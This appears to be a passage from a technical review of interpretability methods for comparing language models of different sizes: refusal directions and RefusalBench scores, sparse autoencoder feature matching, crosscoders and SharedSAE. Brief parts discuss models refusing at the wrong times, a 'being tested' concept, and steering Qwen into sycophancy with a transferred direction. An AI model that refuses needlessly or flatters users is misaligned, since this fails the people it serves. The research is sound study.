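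A model can have a working refusal direction and still refuse at the wrong times. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when the text they receive is flawed. The researchers altered passages so that, for instance, a company's revenue was given as both $10 million and $12 million. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the kind of flaw.

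Accuracy on these refusals rose steadily in OLMo-2, from 5.1% at 1B to 19.3% at 32B, and roughly tripled in Llama 3.1 between 8B and 70B. In Qwen1.5, it stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5B to 72B. General reading ability does not explain the Qwen result, since the family's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% at 4B to 56.1% at 7B.

The scoring gives no credit to a model that declines for the wrong reason. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but named the right flaw in 54.1% of cases. Low scores in small models could therefore come partly from trouble labeling the flaw. The directions described above mostly concern harmful requests, and no one seems to have measured directions for flawed text across model sizes. The scores and the directions therefore can't show whether a stronger internal reading leads to better refusals.

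Muhamed and colleagues also compared OLMo-2 models after two stages of post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. One stage teaches the model to imitate example answers, and the next, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of better and worse answers. At every size, the models refused more accurately after the second stage, with a 3.4-fold gain at 7B. Going from 1B to 32B brought a 3.8-fold gain, so a single training stage can matter about as much as a 32-fold increase in size.

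### Why refusal is harder to track than truth

Developers decide which requests a model should refuse, and they mostly teach this in post-training. They can use different data or methods for different sizes, so a change in the refusal direction between a 2B and a 27B chat model may come from those differences rather than from size. Truth is different, because a statement's truth does not depend on the model, and base models already distinguish true statements from false ones.

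Models of similar size and ability can refuse very differently. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three models of about 2B to 3B parameters that answer 30% to 32% of questions correctly. They differ in how they handle questions about events after their training data ends, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of such questions that it failed to answer correctly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal rates vary less within model families than between them and attributes this more to post-training than to size, although its tests of the difference were not statistically significant.

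The wording of refusals can also change with model size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 14% of Qwen3-8B's refusals contained an apology or regret, compared with 61% of Qwen3-32B's, while Llama's 8B and 70B models hardly differed in form. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals partly by phrases such as "I'm sorry". With that method, a change in how often a model apologizes could look like a change in how often it refuses.

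Kissane and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse many requests before post-training, and that refusal directions from tuned models also work in them. Arditi and colleagues warn that contrasting harmful and harmless prompts may capture danger as much as refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B that diverge most in late layers. Wu and Wei found that probes for harmful requests improve with size in base models, so a refusal direction could seem to become clearer simply because larger models recognise harm better.

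Many small models have no safety-trained version, which is why *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) compares model sizes using emotions instead of refusal. Researchers could solve this by giving every size of a pretrained family, such as Pythia, the same post-training and measuring each model before and after. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring their direction at checkpoints during safety training to see when the sensitivity to words appears. Doing this at several sizes would show whether larger models start with a stronger refusal direction or acquire it from the same training.

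## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

Every comparison so far began with a label that researchers chose in advance, such as "false statement" or "refusal". Sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. A researcher would train one dictionary on a small model and another on a large one, pair up their latents, and treat the large model's unpaired latents as candidates for concepts that appear as models get larger. But even two dictionaries trained on the same model can leave more than half of their latents unpaired.

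### Why directions cannot be compared

Within one model, the usual measure of similarity between the directions of two latents, u and v, is the cosine, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Between model sizes, the cosine is usually undefined, because the dot product requires both vectors to have the same number of components. A direction in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 components, and one in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584.

Separately trained models do not share coordinates, even when their hidden sizes are equal. Two latents for French text, one from each model, could fire on exactly the same words and still have a cosine near zero. Cosines between unrelated directions in d dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for a hidden size of 4,096.

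Researchers therefore compare properties of the latents that don't depend on the coordinates: when they fire, how people or language models describe them, or how far apart they are within each model.

### Correlating activations on the same text

The commonest method runs the same text through both models and records every latent's activation at every token. For latent i of the small model, with activations aᵢ, and latent j of the large model, with activations bⱼ, the Pearson correlation is

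ρ(i, j) = cov(aᵢ, bⱼ) / (σ(aᵢ) σ(bⱼ)),

where cov is the covariance over tokens and σ the standard deviation. The best match for latent i is the j with the highest ρ(i, j).

Comparing activations token by token requires both models to split the text in the same way, which models in one family normally do. For four models with different tokenizers, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended a window of text in each model until all four windows contained the same characters, then compared activations at the last token. In 93% of cases, the window was a single token in every model.

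Two things can inflate the correlation of the best match. A latent that fires only once in the sample correlates perfectly with any latent that fires only at that same token, so Ognev and colleagues counted only latents that fired at least ten times. The highest correlation also tends to rise with the number of candidates, which favours matches found in a wider dictionary or over more layers.

A small example shows a further problem. Suppose each model has three latents that are either on (1) or off (0), and the text has ten tokens: three weekdays, two months, two digits, two names of courts and one other word. The small model has separate latents for weekdays, months and digits. The large model has one latent for all calendar words, one for digits and one for courts. The correlations are:

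| Small-model latent | Calendar words | Digits | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Months | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Digits | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

"Calendar words" is the best match for both "weekdays" and "months". With a cut-off of 0.4, all three small-model latents have a match in the large model. In the other direction, only two of the large model's three latents have a match in the small model. Anyone reporting a match rate therefore needs to state which dictionary the search started from.

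### One-to-one assignment and optimal transport

Researchers can require a one-to-one pairing so that no two latents share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, it pairs weekdays with calendar words, digits with digits, and months with courts (similarity −0.25), for a total of 1.40. The best alternative pairs months with calendar words and totals 1.17. The chosen pairing makes the large model seem to have lost the concept of months, although it has a latent that fires on every month.

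Optimal transport allows partial matches. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation, and scale the weights in each dictionary to sum to 1. They then look for the cheapest way to move the weight of one dictionary onto the other. Moving weight from latent i to latent j costs

c(i, j) = 2(1 − E[aᵢbⱼ] / √(E[aᵢ²] E[bⱼ²])),

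where E is the average over tokens. The cost is 0 if the two activations are proportional and 2 if the latents never fire together. Their full method adds a small penalty that spreads the weight more evenly.

Without that penalty, all of the weight of "weekdays" in the example goes to "calendar words". "Months" sends 44% of its weight to "calendar words" and 56% to "courts", while "digits" sends 78% to "digits" and 22% to "courts". The large model's court latent has no real counterpart, but the plan has to send weight to it because it holds 22% of that dictionary's energy. The shares alone can therefore mislead. Suvorikova and colleagues also measure how much weight reaches a partner below a chosen transport cost. With a limit of 1, 78% of the weight does so in this example.

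They compare dictionaries trained at the same place in one model. The calculation above uses only activations, so it should also work for two model sizes that read the same tokens.

### Comparing written descriptions

A language model can read the passages where a latent fires most strongly and write a description of it. Researchers can then compare descriptions even if the models they come from don't share coordinates or a tokenizer. In the example, a reader would see at once that "weekdays" and "calendar words" are related.

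But many latents don't get a usable description. Ognev and colleagues scored descriptions for four separately trained dictionaries, and only 4% to 10% of latents met their standard for clarity. A match based on meaning can also be too loose for numerical comparison. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tried pairing latents by meaning alone, with mixed results, and used activation correlations for their main results.

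### Comparing whole spaces

Lan and colleagues asked whether the latents of two models have a similar arrangement, even if no direction in one equals a direction in the other. They put each model's latent directions in the rows of a matrix, with paired latents in the same row, and applied two measures to the two matrices.

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each set of directions, X and Y, to the main ways in which its rows vary. It then looks for weights a and b that make the correlation between Xa and Yb as high as possible, repeats this for further pairs of weights, and averages the results.
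- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. It then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

SVCCA and RSA can both compare models with different hidden sizes. SVCCA is less strict because it can stretch some directions and shrink others to align the two spaces, while RSA requires the pairwise distances in each space to have a similar order.

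The comparisons included two between different sizes of the same model family, Pythia-70M against 160M and Gemma 2 2B against 9B. For Gemma, Lan and colleagues paired latents by their highest correlation over 22,500 tokens. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. For layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model, the remaining pairs scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA, while random pairings of the same latents scored 0.009 and 0.0004.

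These scores show that the arrangement of the paired latents is far from accidental. They provide little evidence about concepts found in only one model, because filtering usually removed about 80% of the pairs. Good individual matches also don't guarantee a high score. Lan and colleagues mention a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

The share of pairs that remains depends heavily on the dictionaries. With ready-made dictionaries, some trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs remained. With dictionaries that Lan and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% did. A size comparison could therefore show many "new" latents only because the large model's dictionary was trained on too few tokens.

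### Emotions in two related Llamas

RSA is simpler when researchers choose the concepts, because they don't have to match features between models. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, built one direction for each of 21 emotion categories, including "neutral", in 12 models from 1B to 8B parameters. Each direction was the average activation at the end of passages about that emotion, minus the average over all 21. Jeong computed the cosine between the directions for each of the 210 pairs of emotions in each model, then measured the rank correlation of these cosines between models.

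Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest value of any pair of instruction-tuned models, at 0.919. Excluding Gemma 3 1B, the ten comparisons among five tuned models ranged from 0.742 to 0.919. Jeong concludes that a model family's identity persists across sizes.

But the 3B descends from the 8B, so they shared much of their geometry from the start. The tuned 3B matches the tuned 8B about as closely as it matches its own base version (0.918). This is good evidence that emotion geometry survives pruning and retraining, but not that two separately trained models of those sizes would develop the same geometry. The scores for unrelated models, such as 0.813 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, are better evidence of that.

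The base version of Gemma 3 1B scored between 0.17 and 0.25 against every other model, including its own tuned version. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997 between unrelated sentences. Jeong regards comparisons with such a model as unreliable. The model's later layers also produced invalid numbers in the 16-bit format Jeong used. If the smallest model on a size ladder had these measurement problems, emotion geometry could seem to appear at the next size up.

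### Two dictionaries, one model

Comparing matches with random pairings shows only that they are better than chance. Researchers also need the same-model baseline, which they get by matching two dictionaries trained on one model. It shows how well latents would match if two models had exactly the same concepts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. Using the same model let them compare the directions of the latents. They paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine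 similarity of at least 0.7.

The dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share fell to 30%. The other 70%, about 92,000 latents, cannot be new concepts, because the model had not changed. But a scan with only one dictionary for each model size could not distinguish such latents from concepts that appear as models grow.

The lower agreement on the larger model makes this worse. If agreement falls as models grow, more latents will appear new even if the concepts stay the same. It isn't clear how much of the fall is due to the model itself, because the Llama dictionary was also four times as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M alone that wider dictionaries agree less. Agreement also fell when more latents were active at a time and rose with longer training. Keeping the expansion factor constant doesn't remove the effect of width,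 because the dictionary then gets wider as the model does.

Reading the unmatched latents doesn't reliably show which ones are noise either. One latent in Pythia-160M fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on short strings inside longer words. A researcher who found the citation latent only in a larger model might reasonably have called it a new concept.

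Comparing a dictionary with others trained from more seeds matches more of its latents, but the share rises slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M with different seeds, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The baseline also depends on the type of dictionary, so a baseline from one type cannot be used for another. Older dictionaries, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did. Lan and colleagues took their dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a ready-made collection for Gemma 2. This collection cannot be used to measure a baseline because, according to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started every dictionary in it from the same random seed.

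### Baselines for activation correlation

Paulo and Belrose calculated their shares of matched features by comparing feature directions, so those shares cannot serve as the baseline for a comparison between model sizes. Two other studies report same-model baselines for activation correlations.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a 130M version of Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Both models had the same training data and tokenizer. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens. They then repeated the search in a Pythia-160M trained from another seed, and in a second set of dictionaries trained on the original Pythia.

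Ognev and colleagues ran a similar check on four models of about 1B to 2B parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They mainly studied a single dictionary shared by all four models, but as a control they also matched separately trained dictionaries.

| Study | What differs between the two dictionaries | Typical best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (mean) | Dictionary seed only | 0.81 |
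| Wang and colleagues (mean) | Dictionary and model seed | 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues (mean) | Dictionary and architecture | 0.74 |
| Ognev and colleagues (median) | Dictionary seed only | 0.770 |
| Ognev and colleagues (median) | Dictionary and model family | 0.44 |

The average of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba mostly reflects retraining rather than the change of architecture. In the baseline, retraining only the dictionary lowers the average to 0.81, and retraining Pythia as well lowers it to 0.76. Changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. This may slightly underestimate the effect of architecture, because the search covered 24 layers of Mamba but only 12 of the second Pythia, and so had twice as many candidates in Mamba.

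Ognev and colleagues found a much larger drop between model families. Their models differ in design, training data and tokenizer, and each dictionary covers a single layer. Pythia models of different sizes share training data and a tokenizer, so they are closer to Wang and colleagues' case. Neither study compares sizes within a family, so neither shows how large the drop would be between model sizes.

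Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation depends on what a latent represents. Correlations near 1 were mostly for simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Latents for more abstract themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, since two latents for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples. A fixed cut-off of, say, 0.7 would therefore mislabel abstract latents as new more often than simple ones. The concepts of being tested and giving in to a user are both abstract, so they would be especially prone to this error.

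### Reporting a match rate

A match rate between two model sizes is hard to interpret without the same-model rate for comparison. Researchers can obtain both by training at least two dictionaries per size with the same settings and applying the same matching rule throughout. The choice of rule affects the rate. When Ognev and colleagues kept only pairs of latents that were each other's best match, their same-model figure rose from 0.770 to 0.871.

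One way to combine the figures is

adjusted match = (m − c) / (s − c),

where m is the match between models, s the match between two dictionaries on one model, and c the match expected by chance. The result is 0 for chance and 1 when the two models match as well as one model matches itself.

For Ognev and colleagues' models, m is 0.44 and s is 0.77. They also matched the raw coordinates of the residual streams instead of latents, which gave 0.14. Taking that as c gives

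(0.44 − 0.14) / (0.77 − 0.14) ≈ 0.48.

Raw coordinates are only a rough substitute for unrelated latents, and with c = 0 the result would be 0.57. So different models agree about half as much as separately trained dictionaries do on one model. The baseline comes from one pair of dictionaries on Qwen3, and a proper comparison would have a baseline for each model.

An average still doesn't identify which latents are new. For that, researchers can check each latent of the large model twice, once against a second dictionary on the same model and once against the small model. Suppose a large-model dictionary has 1,000 latents, with these results:

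| | Match in the small model | No match in the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs in a second large-model dictionary | 210 | 90 |
| Does not recur | 70 | 630 |

Without the second dictionary, researchers would count 720 latents as new, but only 90 of them recur in that dictionary. The overall match rate of 28% is close to the same-model rate of 30%. These 90 are only candidates, because the small model's dictionary may also have missed some of its concepts. To check, researchers could train more dictionaries on the small model, or fit a probe to its activations to predict when the large model's latent fires. If the probe succeeds, the small model represents the concept.

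Wang and colleagues use a version without a cut-off. For each Pythia latent, they subtract its best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. This partly cancels the effect of abstractness, since an abstract latent tends to have low correlations in both models. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of Pythia's latents.

### Partial matches, common features and effects

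Three papers from late 2026 refine Paulo and Belrose's account. Suvorikova and colleagues show that agreement between dictionaries depends on whether researchers compare the latents' directions or their activations. They prove that when dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly, two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but fire in perfect proportion. A latent with no close match by direction may therefore have one by activation.

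Their transport plan also describes splitting, where several narrower latents replace one broad latent. Suppose one latent fires on all calendar words, and another dictionary divides the same activity among latents for weekdays (50%), months (30%) and years (20%). Taken on its own, this part of the plan sends those shares to the three latents. Each narrow latent's similarity to the broad one is the square root of its share, giving 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.7 would accept only the weekday latent.

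They also derive confidence intervals for these shares and for the total cost. The intervals cover the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of documents, but they treat the trained dictionaries as fixed. A result with a narrow interval may still change under a new random seed, so researchers still need several dictionaries per model.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. In their theory, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common in the training text. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

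About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

Peng and colleagues' results are compatible with low agreement between large dictionaries. Seventy per cent of 4,000 latents is 2,800, which is only about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072, so a common core can be stable while most of a large dictionary is not. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents were mostly ones that no other seed recovered, though many unmatched latents fired often. A comparison across model sizes should therefore report match rates separately for common and rare latents. It should also use dictionaries trained on the same text, because changing only the text left at least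 41% of features unmatched. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary, so their results don't show whether the core stays the same as the model grows.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents do the same thing. Li worked with two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five dictionaries from different seeds in each of three set-ups. For each pair of latents matched by direction, Li removed one latent's contribution, measured the change δ in the model's output, and then did the same for its partner, which gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

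Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

that is, if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the set-up. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used a dictionary whose directions had stayed random.

Similar directions were not enough for a pass. Li gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the latents act:

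error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations, and r is the ratio of their strengths. For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, and it then equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two latents whose directions have a cosine of 0.7, the minimum that Paulo and Belrose accepted, have an error of at least 0.51 even if their activations are perfectly proportional.

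In Li's set-ups, predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs. The formula needs directions in a common space, so it cannot be used across model sizes. Researchers can adapt the output test, because language models in one family usually share a vocabulary. They could remove a latent from the small model and its match from the large one, then compare how the next-token probabilities change.

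## Shared dictionaries and linear maps between models

When researchers train a separate dictionary on each model and match the latents afterward, they cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the dictionary training runs. They can skip the matching by training one dictionary on several models at once, so that every latent has a direction in each model. They can also take a dictionary or probe from one model and learn a linear map that carries it into another. Both methods work between models of different widths, but they can make the models look more alike than they are.

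### One code, several decoders

A crosscoder reads the activations of all the models on the same token and combines them into one sparse code. For models m = 1 to M with activations h_m, it computes

z = σ(Σ W_m h_m + b) and ĥ_m = D_m z,

where σ keeps only a few latents active. Each model has its own encoder matrix W_m and decoder matrix D_m, so hidden sizes can differ. Training minimises the total error Σ‖h_m − ĥ_m‖². Each latent has a single activation per token but a separate direction in each model.

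The lengths of those directions indicate which models use the latent. If its directions in models A and B are d_A and d_B, its relative decoder norm is

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A latent with R near 0.5 counts as shared, one near 1 as specific to A, and one near 0 as specific to B. If the two models differ in size, a latent would be a candidate for a new concept when its direction is long in the large model and has almost no length in the small one.

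The lengths are comparable only if the models' activations are on the same scale. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared models with hidden sizes of 1,536 and 3,584 after rescaling each model's activations to a total variance of 1. They measured a direction's length as the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. This sum grows roughly with the square root of the width even if the ordinary length stays the same, so they divided it by the square root of the width. Without this correction, the wider model would seem to account for about 60% of a latent that both models used equally.

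### Differences created by the sparsity penalty

Early crosscoders kept the code sparse by adding a penalty to the loss,

λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖),

where f_j is the activation of latent j. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can make shared latents look specific to one model. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant, and examined the latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model.

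They call the first failure complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 2.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and the latent's activation is 1 whenever the concept occurs. If the true contribution is a, a direction of length x gives a loss of (a − x)² + λx, which is lowest when x is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the direction has length 1.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so the base model seems to lack the concept. In a comparison of model sizes, a concept that is weak in the small model could be missed in the same way and seem to appear only with scale.

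In the second failure, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate latents for the two models to represent a concept they share. The penalty is the same for one latent with a direction of length 1 in each model as for two latents with one such direction each, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one supposedly specific to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

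To detect both failures, they asked what multiple of a latent's chat direction best explains the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖².

Dividing this by the chat model's value gives a ratio near 0 for latents specific to the chat model and near 1 for latents that both models use equally. They also computed the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses. Most of the 3,176 latents that had looked chat-only failed these tests.

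The solution was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. Training then no longer pushes directions toward zero, and describing one concept with two latents uses up two of that fixed number. Most chat-only latents from this version passed the tests. Several fire on different kinds of request that the chat model refuses, and one fires when the user states something false.

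The relative norm also became a better predictor of a latent's effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents most tilted towards the chat model, split them in half by relative norm, and added each half separately to the base model's activations. Adding the more tilted half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the less tilted half. With the penalised crosscoder, the more tilted half did no better than the less tilted half.

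Their ratio can't be applied directly to models of different sizes, because it places one model's direction in the other's residual stream. Researchers would first have to fit a new direction in the small model or learn a linear map between the two models.

### Crosscoders for separately trained models

A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so the two are far more alike than two sizes of Qwen2.5 are. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use a crosscoder on models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained it on 100 million pairs of matching activations from the middle layers.

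They found that an ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared latents even without the penalty, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss twice. The 500 latents most tilted towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 most tilted towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Even these latents had a direction in both models.

Before training, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into shared latents, latents reserved for Llama and latents reserved for Qwen. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from the shared latents and the latents reserved for that model. In the version they studied most closely, they reserved 5% of the latents. One Qwen latent controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama latent controls claims of American superiority. Steering with each latent changed the answers as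 expected. The ordinary crosscoder found only a broader version of the Qwen latent.

On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the reserved design recovered more of the 102 but also tended to label more shared concepts as specific to one model. Every design learned the specific concepts later in training than the shared ones, so stopping training early would make two models look more alike.

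The reserved design can identify candidate concepts that only a larger model has, but it can't count such concepts, because researchers choose the number of reserved latents in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked their candidates without relying on the crosscoder. They used a linear map to translate each latent's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. Reserved latents received the lowest rating more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most tilted latents. A low rating is strong evidence of a difference only if the map is good, since a poor map could also stop the direction from working in the other model.

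Shared latents can also transfer labelled directions between models. The researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared latents closest to it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving closer latents more weight. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the dictionary did not already contain it. The same method could test whether a capitulation direction from a 7B model has any effect in a 3B model.

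Relative norms do not always sort latents into clear groups. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two five-layer models trained on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was a dense transformer and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of several parallel MLPs. Both used the same number of parameters per token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but its latents did not form the usual three groups. With cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, the researchers counted 3,226 latents specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared ones.

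These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. On Chaudhari and colleagues' scale, a latent counts as dense-only even if its direction in the other model is 60% as long as in the dense model. Minder and colleagues used a stricter cut-off for chat-only latents, 0.9 on the same scale, which allows only 20%. They also attribute the clean three-way split in penalised crosscoders to the penalty, so the absence of that split here may be less surprising than it seems.

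Chaudhari and colleagues first tried an ordinary crosscoder, but many of its supposedly shared latents had directions with a cosine near zero between the two models. They concluded that the crosscoder overstated how much the models share. But a cosine near zero is normal between separately trained models, even for a concept that both represent. In their final version, they forced some latents to have the same direction in both models. This constraint is impossible for models of different widths, and for separately trained models of equal width it imposes a common coordinate system that the models may not have.

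### SharedSAE

An ordinary crosscoder needs every model's activations to compute its code, and the code doesn't show which model made a latent fire. To study how concepts change with model size, researchers need to know whether the small model would activate the latent on its own.

Two earlier methods deal with this only in part. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary (USAE) on three vision models. At each step, they encoded the activations of one randomly chosen model and used the code to reconstruct all three models' activations. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, sums the codes of all the models and selects the latents with the largest totals. It first scales every activation to length 1, which discards information about magnitude.

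SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, combines ideas from both:

1. Align the tokens by the window procedure described in the previous section, so that there is one activation per model for the same stretch of text.
2. Pass each activation through that model's own encoder to get a code a_m with an entry for each of 32,768 shared latents.
3. Divide each code by its length and add them up: Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖. The scaled codes are called votes.
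4. Activate the 128 latents with the highest totals in every model. Each model keeps its own activation values for them.
5. In half of the training steps, skip the joint vote and let one randomly chosen model select the 128 latents alone.
6. Rebuild each model's activation from its own code, and also from every other model's code after rescaling.

With x_m as the activation of model m, x̂_m as its reconstruction from its own code, and x̂_(m→m′) as the reconstruction of model m′ from model m's code, the loss is

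L = (1/N) Σ e(x_m, x̂_m) + (λ / N(N − 1)) Σ e(x_m′, x̂_(m→m′)),

plus a small term that revives dead latents. Here N is the number of models, and e is the squared error divided by the squared length of the true activation.

Ognev and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributes, using an earlier version with less data. Without scaling, Gemma received 93% of the vote, because activation lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand between the models. When training never included steps where a single model selected the latents, the dictionary explained only 16% of Gemma's variance with Gemma selecting alone, compared with 73% for the full method. Without the cross-reconstruction term, one model's code explained only 4% of another's variance, compared with 60%.

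When each model selected its own latents, the final dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance. This was 96.6% as much as separate SAEs for the four models, which explained 83.1%. On the same data, USAE explained 76.0% and SPARC 61.3%. The typical latent's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models, about 1.8 times the correlation with post-hoc matching.

Researchers can add a model later without changing the dictionary. They train only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases, while the original models together determine which latents should be active for each token. Half of the time, the new model selects latents alone. When Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn and then added it, the result explained on average 98% as much variance as a separate SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different kind of attention, reached 97%, and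 Hunyuan-1.8B reached about 101%. Researchers can then reuse the existing descriptions of the latents for the new model.

All of these models have about 1B to 2B parameters, and the original four come from different families. The results therefore don't show how well a shared dictionary works across model sizes. A dictionary learned from 1B models might fit an 8B or 70B model much less well.

### Agreement forced by joint training

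Separately trained dictionaries disagree even on a single model. A shared dictionary avoids this source of disagreement because it is trained only once, so SharedSAE's higher correlation doesn't by itself mean that the four models are more alike than post-hoc matching suggests.

Some of the agreement also comes directly from the loss. Without cross-reconstruction, the correlation in the earlier version fell from 0.874 to 0.698.

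Joint selection can have an even larger effect. Ognev and colleagues took the 50 tokens on which each latent fired most strongly in each model, and counted how many were the same in all four models. SPARC's median was 34 when latents were selected jointly, but zero when they were selected separately for each model. SharedSAE's median fell only from 33.5 to 31.5. A study that reported only the joint figures would have ranked SPARC slightly higher than SharedSAE.

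Joint training can't create information that a model lacks. On new text, when latents are selected separately for each model, the encoder receives only that model's activations. If a latent still fires on the right tokens, those activations must contain enough information to detect the concept. The encoder then works much like a probe trained with the other models' latents as labels. High agreement shows that a concept can be read from every model's activations, but it does not show that a dictionary trained on one model alone would have found the concept, or that the model uses it.

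Ognev and colleagues also tested properties that the training did not reward. For 88 of 90 latents they examined, a single description fitted all four models. The evidence about what latents do is weaker, because the average correlation between models was only 0.52 for scores of how a latent responds to text and 0.48 for scores of how it affects output.

A joint dictionary can also make models look more different than they are. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, some latents seemed to belong to a single model. With 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these still did, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% had become too rare to classify. A size comparison on a small sample could therefore make many rare latents look like concepts that only the large model has.

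Researchers can measure such errors by running the same procedure where no difference should appear. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, does this by training a "null" crosscoder with the same settings as its main one. For model sizes, researchers could train a crosscoder on two Pythia models of the same size with different random seeds. If it marks 200 latents as specific to one of them, finding 200 such latents between two sizes would not be evidence of new concepts.

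### Linear maps between residual streams

Learning a map between two models is cheaper than training a joint dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of sizes in three families. For a small model A and a large model B, they learned an upward and a downward map,

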